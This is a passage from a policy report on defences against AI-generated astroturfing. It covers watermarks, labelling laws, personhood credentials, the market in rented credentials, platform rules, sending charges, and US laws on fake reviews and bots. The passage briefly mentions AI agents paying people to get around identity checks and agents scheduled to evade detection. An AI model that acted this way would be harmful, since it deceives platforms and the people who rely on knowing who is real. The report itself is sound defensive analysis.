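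Nemecek and colleagues point out that if a company gave each customer a separate watermark key, it could work out whose account had produced a text. This could help show how many people are behind a set of messages, because a thousand comments with the same customer's mark would be much less convincing as the views of a thousand residents. But the company could also identify the author of an anonymous complaint, and an operator could spread the work over many accounts, as the person behind the Bangladeshi operation did with 29. Anthropic says its watermark identifies no person or organisation, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

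### Images, audio and video

Marks are more useful in images, recordings and videos than in text. Software can slightly alter millions of pixels in an image without anyone noticing, while a 20-word comment offers only a few choices of word. These other media are also usually shared as files, which can carry a signed record. AI companies have largely settled on C2PA for them, according to InfoQ (2026). Since May 2026, OpenAI has put both a signed record and a SynthID watermark into the images it generates. The watermark may survive a screenshot that removes the record.

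The public can also check these marks more easily. OpenAI has a web page for checking images and audio, and Anthropic has a free tool that reads the signed records in its files. Fact-checkers still have to upload an image to each company's system separately, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. The EU's code of practice could let them automate this.

Watermarks in generated images could help expose synthetic personas. If "Carol" has a generated profile picture, it may carry a watermark even though her comments are too short to carry one. The operator could avoid this by stealing a photograph, as the Internet Research Agency's staff did, or by using an image generator that doesn't add watermarks.

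Signed records can also support genuine evidence. A resident who photographs a polluted river with a camera that signs its files can better rebut a factory owner who calls the picture a deepfake. This would weaken the liar's dividend, but only for people who own such a camera and whose files keep their signed records.

### What labels do to readers

Readers learn about a mark only if someone turns it into a visible label. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the US and the UK. An AI label made people rate a headline as less accurate and less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". The label made readers more suspicious but not more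 discerning, which is also what Köbis and Mossink found when they tested warnings about machine-written text.

Labels may be even less effective against a good argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies. They told some participants an AI had written the message, told others a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. This is compatible with the result for headlines, because readers have to take a headline on trust but can judge an argument for themselves.

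Labelling AI content may also lead people to trust unlabelled content too much. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false headlines carried a warning, participants rated the headlines without one as more accurate than they would have otherwise. Those warnings marked stories as false, while an AI label only gives the content's origin, so its effect might be weaker.

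If the labels are accurate, a missing label usually justifies only a little extra trust in a comment. Suppose 30 of 100 comments are fake and a website labels six of them. Of the remaining 94 comments, 24 are fake, so a reader who treated a missing label as proof of a human author would be wrong about 26% of the time.

### What the law requires

Three major sets of rules on marking and labelling were in force by December 2026.

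| Law | In force since | Whether it covers text | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | August 2, 2026 (December 2 for marking by older systems) | Yes | AI providers, and organisations that publish certain AI content |
| California's AI Transparency Act | August 2, 2026 | No, only images, video and audio | Providers of AI systems with over a million monthly users |
| China's labelling measures | September 1, 2025 | Yes | AI services, platforms and users |

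Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. The EU amended the act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which gave systems on the market before August 2 until December 2 to comply, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). That deadline has passed. The duty does not apply to tools that only help with standard editing, and Information Age reports an exception for "very short text", which could include many of the comments that astroturfers post.

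The code of practice that accompanies Article 50 is voluntary, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). About 190 organisations had signed it by August, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. A company that does not sign must still obey the law but can do so in another way.

Article 50 also requires organisations to put visible labels on deepfakes and on AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility for publishing it, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains. A lobbying group can therefore publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor checks it and the group takes responsibility for it. A private letter to a councillor would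 not normally need a label either, because it is not published. People must also be told when they are talking to an AI system, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, so an AI agent that chats as "Carol" without disclosing that it is an AI would probably break the rules.

California's law requires large AI providers to put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems generate, and to offer users a visible one. They must also provide the free recognition tools that SB 1159 lets state agencies use. From January 2027, large online platforms will have to show users the provenance information they find in files, but none of these requirements applies to written comments.

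China's measures have the most extensive requirements for text. AI services generally have to add a visible notice to generated text and put a hidden label in the metadata of files. Platforms must check for these labels and tell users when content is, or may be, AI-generated. People who post AI-generated content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user can ask a service for content without the visible notice, but the service must keep a record of the request for at least six months. An operator abroad who downloads a Chinese open model doesn't use such a service, so no service adds a notice to the text or records who requested it.

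## Proving that an account belongs to a person

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person. It does not reveal who the person is, and each issuer gives a person only one. Such credentials could therefore show, at least roughly, how many people are behind a thousand comments, which detection software and watermarks cannot do. Adler and colleagues described them in 2024, building on cryptographic research that began in the 1980s. They believe AI cannot pass for a person offline or forge advanced cryptography, and their design relies on both limits.

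### How a credential works

Suppose Maria wants to join an online forum that allows one account per person. She first enrols with an issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company. The issuer checks that she is a real person and that she has not enrolled before. If it relies on tax numbers, for example, it can check hers and mark it as used. Her phone then creates two matching keys, which are long numbers. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones. The issuer does not have to record which public key belongs to which tax number.

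When Maria signs up to the forum, her phone has to prove that it holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the list. If it revealed which one, websites could use that key to track her. The phone therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A common illustration involves a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or leaves them in place, and shows them again. Anyone who sees the colours can tell whether the friend swapped them, while someone who is guessing will be right about half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so after 20 correct answers the friend can be confident that the balls differ. But the friend still doesn't know which is red. In the same way, the forum can be confident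 that Maria's key is on the list without learning which key it is.

The forum also has to know whether Maria already has an account. Her phone computes a pseudonym from her private key and the name of the website:

pseudonym = *H*(private key, website),

where *H* is a function that nobody can reverse in practice. The phone also proves that it did this calculation correctly. If Maria tries to open a second account, her phone will produce the same pseudonym and the forum can refuse. If she breaks the rules, the forum can ban that pseudonym, and she cannot return under another name. On a dating site her pseudonym is a different number, and nobody can link the two, even if both websites and the issuer pool their records.

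Credentials also need to expire or require a fresh check from time to time. Otherwise, if Maria sold hers, the buyer could use it indefinitely. Expiry helps if she loses her phone, because an issuer that kept no record of which key is hers cannot cancel the credential.

Maria can still call herself Carol, invent a career in nursing and paste in comments from a chatbot. But she can have only one account for each issuer the forum accepts. If it accepts three issuers, she could have three accounts, which is much less of a problem than 300.

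### Ways to check that a person is real and unique

Governments already try to give each person only one passport or tax number, so official documents are an obvious starting point. Many passports contain a chip with signed data, which is much harder to fake than a photograph of a driving licence. The government of British Columbia already issues a similar credential. But Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that around 850 million people have no official identification.

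EU law requires every member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. The wallet is an app that holds official identification data, unique to each person within a country. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) examines how the wallet could serve as proof of personhood. A website can ask a wallet to prove that it holds this data without revealing a name or date of birth. But unless the wallet uses a zero-knowledge proof, websites can recognise the same credential when it appears again. Every organisation that asks for this proof must also register, which is a lot to expect of a small forum.

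The wallet can create a separate pseudonym for each website. The current design lets users have several on the same site and delete them, so the pseudonyms cannot stop one person from opening many accounts. The European Commission has discussed a stricter version as a defence against troll farms, but the design still did not support one when Porcelli wrote in autumn 2026.

Porcelli proposes placing one registered organisation between wallets and websites. It would check a person's wallet and sign a limited number of tokens without seeing them, like signing a sealed envelope through carbon paper. The person's browser would then spend a token on each website, and nobody could trace the token back to the wallet. This solves the registration problem, but someone who kept creating new pseudonyms could still collect extra tokens.

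World ID scans people's irises with a device called the Orb to check that they have not enrolled before, and gives each website a zero-knowledge proof and a separate pseudonym. Nearly everyone has an iris, so this method could include people without identity documents. But users have to get to an Orb, and they cannot replace their eyes if the data leaks. They also have to trust the company to delete or protect their scans, according to The Conversation. World expected in its white paper that determined attackers might fool or compromise an Orb, as Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman note in *Compressed to 0* (2024).

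In other systems, members vouch for one another. *The Price of Forgery* (Porobov, 2026) says BrightID has done this for years without documents, biometrics or a central operator. A person's friends can confirm that she exists, but they may not know that her colleagues have vouched for her under another name. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) explores "pseudonym parties", where people get a credential by turning up in person. If all the parties happen at the same time, nobody can attend two, but people who are ill or have to work that day could miss out.

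A passkey is a private key that replaces a password. Its owner usually unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, so a login suggests that somebody was at the device. But one person can create any number of passkeys, so they do not limit how many accounts that person can open. Passkeys are therefore not proof of personhood, although they are sometimes mistaken for it.

| Method | What it proves | What it reveals | Who may be left out |
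|---|---|---|---|
| Official document or wallet | An official record exists for this person, and the issuer has not accepted it before | The person's identity, at least to the issuer | People without papers or, for a wallet, a suitable phone |
| Iris scan | Nobody has enrolled with this iris before | Biometric data to the operator, but only a pseudonym to websites | People who cannot reach an Orb or refuse a scan |
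| Vouching | Other members believe the person is real, though the person may have enrolled twice | Social connections, at least to the system | People who know no members |
| Passkey | Somebody probably unlocked a device | A key that differs for each website | People without a suitable device |

### Who uses these checks

World had verified about 18 million people by 2026, according to its own count (cited in Porcelli). That is three times the 6 million sign-ups it announced in July 2024, but only about 0.2% of the world's population, so a website that required World's credential would exclude almost everyone. World is trying to make the credential more useful. In July 2026, its foundation raised $52 million to expand World ID on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, 2026). In October, World launched tools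 for banks (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, 2026).

World also opened its identity app for download in more than 150 countries that month. Users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, so downloads are a poor measure of how many people have a credential. The project laid off staff in June, as TechSpot reported in *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026). If a private issuer ran out of money, websites that relied on it would need another way to tell the issuer's users apart.

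Data-protection authorities have repeatedly intervened against World. In March 2024, Spain's authority ordered it to stop collecting data, and that December, Bavaria's authority told it to give people a proper way to have their data deleted. In January 2025, Brazil's authority banned payments for iris scans because they could undermine free consent. In May 2025, a Kenyan court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there. Adler and colleagues note that authorities lifted some of the early restrictions.

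Reddit has chosen a lighter approach, announcing in March 2026 that it would label automated accounts and that it would ask only suspicious-looking accounts to prove that a person was behind them. This was still its policy in November, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). The policy spares most users a check, but a convincing synthetic persona may never look suspicious. The Zurich researchers who secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit could also have passed a simple human check, because people were behind those accounts. To stop one person from running many accounts, the check has to show that each account belongs to a different person.

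Reddit also relies on detection. Its AI systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*.

### The market in rented credentials

Anyone with a credential can open an account and hand it to somebody else. The cryptography cannot prevent this, because the account belongs to a verified person. But an operator has to find and pay a different person for each account on a website, which costs far more than renting phone numbers.

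An SMS verification costs an average of $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, so verifying 10,000 accounts costs $1,000 to $2,600. If each account instead needed a credential rented for $20, the total would be $200,000. In the earlier example, where each account sends 20 messages and each success is worth $50, the cost per message would rise from 2.3 cents to $1.01. To break even, the sender would need one success in every 50 messages instead of one in 2,170.

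Bans would also hurt operators more. Suppose an operator wants to keep 10,000 accounts running for a year, and the platform removes half of them every five weeks. The operator has to buy about 60,000 accounts, which costs $15,600 at 26 cents each or $1.2 million at $20 each. The operator also needs 60,000 different people, because the platform can refuse anyone whose pseudonym it has already banned.

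The $20 is illustrative, but the few reported prices are similar. In 2023, Gizmodo relayed a report that people in China were buying World credentials from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere for as little as $30. A forum post called *Economic security of proof of humanity* estimated $20 to $100 for a credential in another system. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents offer people a median of $25 for tasks that include getting around identity checks. None of these figures shows what 10,000 credentials would cost. A bulk buyer might negotiate a discount, or might run out of willing sellers and have to pay more.

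Porobov notes that there is no public figure for the cost of defeating each kind of check, and proposes an auction to measure it. An organisation would offer to buy verified identities from any account holder, starting at a low price and raising it until sellers offered large numbers of fake accounts. The result would depend on how many identities the organisation could afford to buy. If an attacker spends $5,000 on setup and $10 on each fake, selling 50 is profitable only above $110 each, but selling 5,000 is profitable above $11 each. A small test could therefore make a check look much stronger than it is.

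World has tried to make its credentials harder to sell. According to The Block, it changed its sign-up process, and people can reclaim an ID by having an Orb scan them again. A buyer therefore risks losing the credential to the seller. But trading continued afterwards. The Singapore Police Force (2024) arrested five people over an alleged business in which recruiters got others to sign up for accounts, then took over the accounts in exchange for cash. ForkLog reported that police seized more than 200 mobile phones. World told DL News that the suspects had no connection with the company and that police were not investigating it.

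The best evidence on renting comes from Idena, a small network that paid its members in cryptocurrency. Every one to three weeks, all members took a test at the same time, with two minutes to solve six picture puzzles, so hardly anyone could maintain more than two or three accounts. Idena also locked a fifth of each member's earnings in the account. A seller could later withdraw this money and destroy the identity, which made buying an account outright risky.

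These rules kept out bots and discouraged people from selling accounts, but operators started paying people to take the tests and controlling the accounts themselves. Ohlhaver and colleagues report that 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts by May 2022. They found little sign that the people being paid could hold the operators responsible, and some of the photographs they collected showed children taking part. They infer that most of these people did not understand what they had given away. This is plausible, although some may have willingly traded control for cash.

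Each account earned $2 to $14 per round, for about half an hour's work. If operators could rent people for that much, 10,000 accounts would cost $20,000 to $140,000 per round, so a short campaign could cost much less than $200,000. However, the income that attracted the operators came from Idena itself. People would have less reason to rent out a credential that pays them nothing, at least until astroturfers offered money for it.

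Whether $20 is enough to stop an operation depends on its size. Paying a different person $20 for each of the broadband industry's 8.5 million fake comments in 2017 would have cost $170 million, about 40 times what the campaign cost. But credentials for the four synthetic personas that swung the count on a parking scheme in the earlier example would cost only $80. A state could also afford 10,000 credentials, which would cost less than a fifth of the Internet Research Agency's monthly budget in 2016, though it would have to rely on 10,000 people to keep quiet.

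The price of fake engagement depends on how long accounts last. Novaknown reports that upvotes on Reddit cost about two cents each, and that 40 cents' worth can lift a planted post high enough for chatbots to quote it. If every upvote came from a newly rented $20 credential, those 20 upvotes would cost $400. But if each account survived long enough to vote on 1,000 posts, the price would fall back to two cents per vote. Platforms would still have to find and remove rented accounts, although each removal would cost the astroturfer more.

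### Objections and replies

People may be afraid to speak freely if they need a credential to post, even one without their name on it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that neither the issuer nor the websites can trace what someone does with a credential. They also argue that institutions with no other way to stop fake accounts might start demanding legal identification, which would be much worse for privacy. That comparison is fair for a website that would otherwise ask for a passport, but less persuasive for a forum that currently doesn't ask for identification.

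Even when people use a credential, websites can still recognise them by other details, such as their browser or network address. A dishonest site could also falsely claim to need a photo of someone's passport to renew a credential, and most people could not tell whether the request was genuine.

Issuers could also become powerful. A government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a company could decide which websites may use its system. Adler and colleagues propose having several issuers, so that people can choose one they trust and try another if the first turns them away. But this also lets each person open more accounts. If a website accepts three issuers, an operator who wants 10,000 accounts may need only about 3,300 people instead of 10,000. Having several issuers also gives little protection if they all rely on the same passport, because a government could affect them all by canceling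 it.

Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, also co-founded the company that developed World ID. The paper says it does not endorse World ID or any other system. But the connection illustrates the worry about concentrated power, since the same person would influence both a leading source of machine-written text and a leading way for people to prove they are human.

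Coercion is harder to deal with. Short expiry periods and repeated checks limit how long somebody can use a stolen credential, and World lets a victim take one back with a second scan. But these measures work only if the victim is free to act. An employer or a violent partner could take a person to every check, and trafficked workers in scam compounds probably could not leave to find an Orb. Adler and colleagues expect people to be reluctant to sell a credential if they can have only one, but Idena's experience suggests that many will still rent theirs out if they are poor or do not understand what it is for.

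Credentials may also shut out people who cannot get them, such as refugees who have lost their papers. Adler and colleagues recommend accepting several kinds of proof, offering alternatives for essential services, and keeping credentials optional where possible. They point out that suspicion of strangers excludes people too. An immigrant whose fluent, AI-assisted letter looks fake to a housing officer might benefit from proof that a person sent it.

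A credential may not stay optional in practice. Adler and colleagues argue that once trustworthy users choose to verify their AI agents, others will assume that an unverified agent has something to hide. The same reasoning applies to people. If most commenters on a forum have a credential, readers may dismiss those without one as bots, including refugees who could not get one and whistleblowers who were afraid to.

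### AI agents that act for real people

A website that wants to keep out synthetic personas may not want to ban all AI agents. Someone selling a bicycle, for example, might have an agent answer buyers and arrange a pickup time. With a personhood credential, the agent could prove that it acts for a real person without revealing who that is. World has outlined such checks for its own system, according to EconoTimes.

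The website could then apply its limits to the person instead of the software. Suppose a buyer sends ten agents to make low offers for the bicycle, so that the seller thinks it is worth less. If all ten must use the buyer's credential, the website will see the same pseudonym behind each offer and can count them as one. If the agents break the rules, the website can suspend the buyer. Porcelli's design similarly lets a program use its owner's tokens, but gives it no extra ones.

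This arrangement allows AI-written text as long as nobody uses it to pose as many people. A website meant only for conversations between people would need further checks, because users could verify themselves and then let an agent take over. It could look for accounts that are active at all hours, but a cautious operator can schedule an agent to stop for several hours a day. The credential is also of limited help to someone who suffers a loss. If an agent takes payment for a bicycle that does not exist, the website can ban the agent's owner, but the buyer still needs that person's name to sue.

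## Platform rules, charges for sending and laws against deception

Fake accounts are removed mostly by platforms, under rules they write themselves, because a platform can ban an account without knowing who owns it, while a court case requires a defendant.

### What platforms forbid

Meta, X, YouTube and LinkedIn let people post AI-written text. Their rules mostly concern how an account behaves and whether it misleads people about its owner or its popularity.

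| Platform | AI-written text | Automation | False identity | Fake popularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Allowed | No posting or opening accounts at very high frequency | No fake accounts | No trade in likes, shares or follows |
| X | Allowed, but automated AI replies need X's approval | Allowed within limits | No invented identities that deceive or disrupt | No automated likes or mass-registered accounts |
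| YouTube | Allowed, but realistic AI video needs a label | No automated views, likes or comments | No impersonation | No trade in views, likes or subscribers |
| LinkedIn | Allowed | No unapproved tools that send messages or invitations | Members must use their real names | No fake engagement |

X's *Automation rules* forbid unsolicited automated messages. A program may answer somebody who mentions its account to ask for help, but it may not automatically reply to everyone who uses a certain word. People can use pseudonyms, because X bans invented identities only when they deceive or disrupt.

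Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy comes closest to a ban on synthetic consensus. It covers networks of accounts that one person or group controls to deceive others. Meta also restricts accounts that post at a moderate pace if their posts are repetitive. Repetition is a less useful clue when language models write the posts, since a thousand personas can each post at an ordinary pace in different words.

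These rules target the right things, but platforms still have to find the accounts that break them. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta acted against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts, up from 692 million the quarter before (Meta, 2026). Over the same period, its estimate of the share of daily users who were fake rose from 4% to 5%. Facebook had about 2.1 billion daily users in late 2023, the last period for which Meta published the number, and 5% of that would be more than 100 million accounts. The share of daily users who are fake is a better measure of enforcement than the number of removals, which depends heavily on how many fake accounts people try to open. Meta now publishes these figures less often because it has switched to reporting twice a year (Meta, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026).

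Platforms have done less well in independent tests. In 2024, Radivojevic and colleagues ran bots based on models like ChatGPT on major platforms, which neither detected nor removed them, according to *AB 410*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill about bots. But the bots posted only harmless test messages, so the platforms had little to notice. When the NATO centre ran a harder test by buying fake engagement, the platforms removed about half of the accounts involved within five weeks.

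X became stricter in February 2026, when its head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that it could suspend any account that had no human tapping on the screen, along with associated accounts, according to PiunikaWeb. Developers who used X's official interface could continue. A check for tapping would catch many AI agents, but it would miss a troll factory that employs people to tap, and it might wrongly flag some people who post with assistive software.

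### New accounts, locations and payments

Platforms also limit how much a new account can do. In the earlier example, where an account costs 26 cents, cutting the number of messages it can send from 20 to five nearly triples the cost of each message. The limit also restricts honest newcomers, but only until their accounts are older.

Since November 2025, X has displayed the country where an account appears to be based, and Facebook has long shown where the managers of a page are. This can expose someone who claims to be in Texas but posts from another continent. X warns that the location can be wrong if the user is travelling or uses a VPN, which can route a connection through another country. Even a correct location does not show whether one person runs 50 accounts there.

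Some platforms pay users whose posts attract attention, which gives people a reason to fake it. X's scheme rewards engagement from paying subscribers. YouTube clarified in July 2025 that mass-produced, repetitive videos cannot earn advertising money. Akintaro (2025) reports in *Meta cracks down on Facebook content fraud, deletes 500,000 accounts* that Meta acted against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of that year. Despite the headline, Meta's measures included showing the accounts' posts to fewer people and stopping their payments. Like curl's decision to stop paying for reports, withholding payment removes the motive of people who post for money, but it does not affect an operator with a government salary.

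### Rules for bulk email

No single company runs email, but Google and Yahoo have so many users that senders have to meet their conditions. Since February 2024, both have required bulk senders to authenticate their messages, which makes it harder for a fraudster to use a charity's address. Google counts anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail addresses as a bulk sender, while Yahoo gives no number. Bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing emails with one click, honour those requests within two days, and keep spam complaints below 0.3% of delivered messages.

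Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. This is good evidence that senders complied, but weak evidence that fraud fell, because authentication only verifies which domain sent a message, and a fraudster can register a new domain and authenticate it properly.

The rules work best against a sender who annoys many people from one address. Twenty senders that look unrelated could each send 4,000 messages a day, or 80,000 in total, without any of them counting as a bulk sender. Google also asks small senders to authenticate and avoid complaints, but a few thousand messages produce few complaints by which to judge a sender. Well-written personal emails may also draw fewer complaints, and people who believe a scam do not report it. The bulk rules do not apply when thousands of residents each send one AI-written letter from their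 own account.

### Making senders pay

Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed a way to restore a cost in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992). The sender's computer would have to solve a puzzle for each message, as a kind of postage. In a later version called Hashcash, the computer looks for a number *n* such that

*H*(recipient, date, *n*) begins with *k* zeros,

where *H* is a function that turns any input into an unpredictable string of ones and zeros. Finding *n* takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, or about a million if *k* is 20, but the recipient can check it with one calculation. The sender can't reuse the answer for someone else, because the recipient's address is part of the puzzle. If each puzzle takes ten seconds, one computer can send at most 8,640 messages a day. Somebody who sends 30 emails uses five minutes of computing and may never notice.

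Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton objected in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that spammers can solve the puzzles on hijacked computers. They calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be to stop spam despite this. Using data on how much email a large internet provider's customers sent, they found that puzzles that hard would have prevented a significant number of honest customers from sending their usual volume.

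Cheap personalised text strengthens this objection for honest bulk senders, because a charge must exceed what an abusive message earns in order to deter it. The Storm network's pharmacy emails each brought in less than a thousandth of a cent, so even a tiny charge would have made them unprofitable. Suppose a personalised phishing email costs three cents, 1.5% of recipients click, and each click is worth $3.20. Each email then earns a profit of 1.8 cents, so the charge would have to be more than 2,000 times the one that would have stopped Storm. At the 54% click rate in Heiding and colleagues' trial, the profit would be about $1.70. To thank its 20,000 donors, the charity would pay $360 at a charge of 1.8 cents per email and $34,000 at $1.70.

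Puzzles would be impractical at either price. If a rented processor costs four cents an hour, a puzzle that costs 1.8 cents to solve takes 27 minutes, which is far too long for somebody writing on an old phone.

A two-cent charge for sending is less of a burden on an individual letter-writer than it used to be. A tenant who saves ten minutes by using a chatbot can easily afford it, but so can a developer who wants four synthetic personas to support a car park.

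A refundable deposit could make sending a message a costly signal again, because dishonest senders, whose messages fewer people want, would lose more of their deposits than honest ones. Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed this in *An Economic Answer to Unsolicited Communication* (2004). The sender puts up a deposit, which the recipient can keep if the message was a waste of time. If the deposit is *D* and a share *s* of recipients keep it, each message costs the sender *sD* on average. With a $2 deposit, a charity whose donors keep 1% of deposits pays two cents per message, while a spammer whose recipients keep 80% pays $1.60.

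The charity would still need $40,000 up front to write to all its donors at once. Recipients might also keep deposits from honest people they disagree with. The bigger problem is that deposits work less well against convincing deception than against unwanted advertising, because the recipient has to recognise a bad message. Someone who believes a romance scammer will return the deposit, as will a councillor who takes a fake letter for a real one.

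Some charges are already in use. LinkedIn gives paying members a limited number of credits for writing to strangers and returns a credit if the recipient replies within 90 days. This discourages messages that are unlikely to get a reply, but language models are good at writing messages that people answer. Since 2025, Telegram has let users charge strangers who message them. Computational postage is also still used on the web, where a program called Anubis makes visitors' browsers solve a small puzzle to slow down software that copies whole sites.

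### The US ban on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has a rule against fake reviews, reproduced in FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025). The rule forbids businesses to write, create or sell reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described. It also forbids them to buy such reviews if they knew or should have known the reviews were false. Nobody may buy or sell followers, likes or views that they knew or should have known were fake, if these can exaggerate someone's importance for a commercial purpose. This last condition means the rule probably doesn't cover a political candidate who buys followers to impress voters.

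The rule does not depend on who or what wrote the text. Customers can have a chatbot write up their honest experiences, but a company is in breach if an employee invents one, even without using a chatbot. The rule therefore avoids the main weakness of detection software, though the FTC has to find evidence about the reviewer.

Courts can impose up to $53,088 per knowing violation of the FTC's rule on fake reviews. Customers and honest competitors cannot sue under the rule, according to FTC staff guidance, and a site that merely hosts reviews has no duty to investigate them. Amazon, which has limited incentives to remove fake reviews, is therefore not liable under the rule for the ones other sellers buy.

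The FTC did little publicly for the first year. In December 2025, it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) describes how, on the same day, the agency cancelled a 2024 order that had banned Rytr, an AI writing service, from offering a tool that generated reviews. Mondaq reported that the FTC said its original complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. The reversal leaves responsibility mainly with the businesses that use such tools to deceive people.

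The first known case under the rule was brought in April 2026 against TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews and that bots had posted comments from fake profiles on the company's Facebook and Instagram pages. Even 1,000 violations would cost $53 million at the maximum penalty. The final order set a $4 million judgment, but the company and its owners have to pay only $750,000 because, according to the FTC, they cannot afford the rest. The order also covered false health claims, so the judgment might have been smaller for the reviews alone.

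In May 2026, the US Department of Justice and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which advertised local repair firms that did not exist (National Law Review, *Seeing Stars*, 2026). The defendants, their employees and their relatives allegedly wrote the firms' five-star reviews (Inside Privacy, *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*). The plaintiffs are seeking civil penalties.

The clothing retailer Shein agreed in November to pay $100 million over claims about its reviews, delivery times and cotton. D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* that Shein did not admit liability. The settlement bars Shein from suppressing negative reviews. A shop that shows 1,000 genuine compliments and hides 400 genuine complaints uses no false text, but it misrepresents how many of its customers are satisfied.

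These cases are few compared with the hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews that Amazon blocks in a year. If fake reviews earn a company $100,000 and getting caught costs $750,000, buying them is profitable on average unless the chance of getting caught is above 13%.

### Bots and artificial voices

Since 2019, California's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and so encourage a purchase or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable under this section.

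An accuser therefore has to prove that the account was a bot, that its user intended to mislead people about this, and that the aim was a sale or a vote. The law defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the actions are "not the result of a person", so an operator who reviews each post could argue that it doesn't apply. The law also leaves out most astroturfing aimed at officials. The air district's vote on gas heaters was not an election, so the law would not have covered bots that wrote to its board. California's newer law, SB 1159, might now cover them.

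California's bot law sets no penalty of its own. Prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under the state's general law on unfair business practices, but there appears to be no public record of the state enforcing the bot law this way.

A 2025 California bill, AB 410, would have extended the duty to bots used for any purpose and added civil penalties. It stalled in committee that August, according to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025). In September 2026, the state passed a separate law on customer service chatbots, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

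US rules on automated calls require much less proof. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 forbids most calls to mobile phones that use an artificial or prerecorded voice, unless the recipient has agreed to them. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A recipient who sues does not have to prove deception, and the caller has to prove consent. Damages are $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate.

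The Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the act, so they may reject the ruling. The ruling also covers only voices, not text messages written by a language model.

The best-known case came just before that ruling, in January 2024, when thousands of voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the primary. The FCC fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for falsifying the caller's number rather than for imitating the voice. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, paid $1 million. A jury acquitted Kramer of state criminal charges in 2025. The most effective penalties thus came from older rules about phone numbers and from pressure on a company that was easy to find.

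### The free-speech objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that a law requiring every bot to identify itself, as AB 410 proposed, would violate the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. The group said that a chatbot's output can be a person's speech passed through a program, and that a law covering harmless bots serves no significant public interest.

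The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the connection between a system's output and a person weakens as the system becomes more autonomous, a point that Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised in a 2024 Supreme Court case. It also noted that courts often uphold disclosure rules because these rules leave speakers free to say anything. But the committee accepted that some people control a model's output so closely that it expresses their own views. To reduce the conflict, it proposed exempting bots that work under human oversight.

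That exemption makes the law easier to defend, but an operator could avoid the law by having someone approve "Carol's" comments. Enforcement would also threaten anonymity. Labeling an account a bot doesn't reveal who runs it, but an official who doubts that an account is human may need to find out, and a whistleblower who posts under a pseudonym has good reason to fear that.

The objection is much weaker against a law that punishes deception for gain, because free-speech law gives fraud little protection. California's law is limited to such deception, which helps explain why it covers so little. A general duty to disclose would also do little about synthetic consensus. Bot labels wouldn't show whether a thousand accounts belonged to one operator or a thousand, and people could still run invented personas by hand without any label.

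### Operators in other countries

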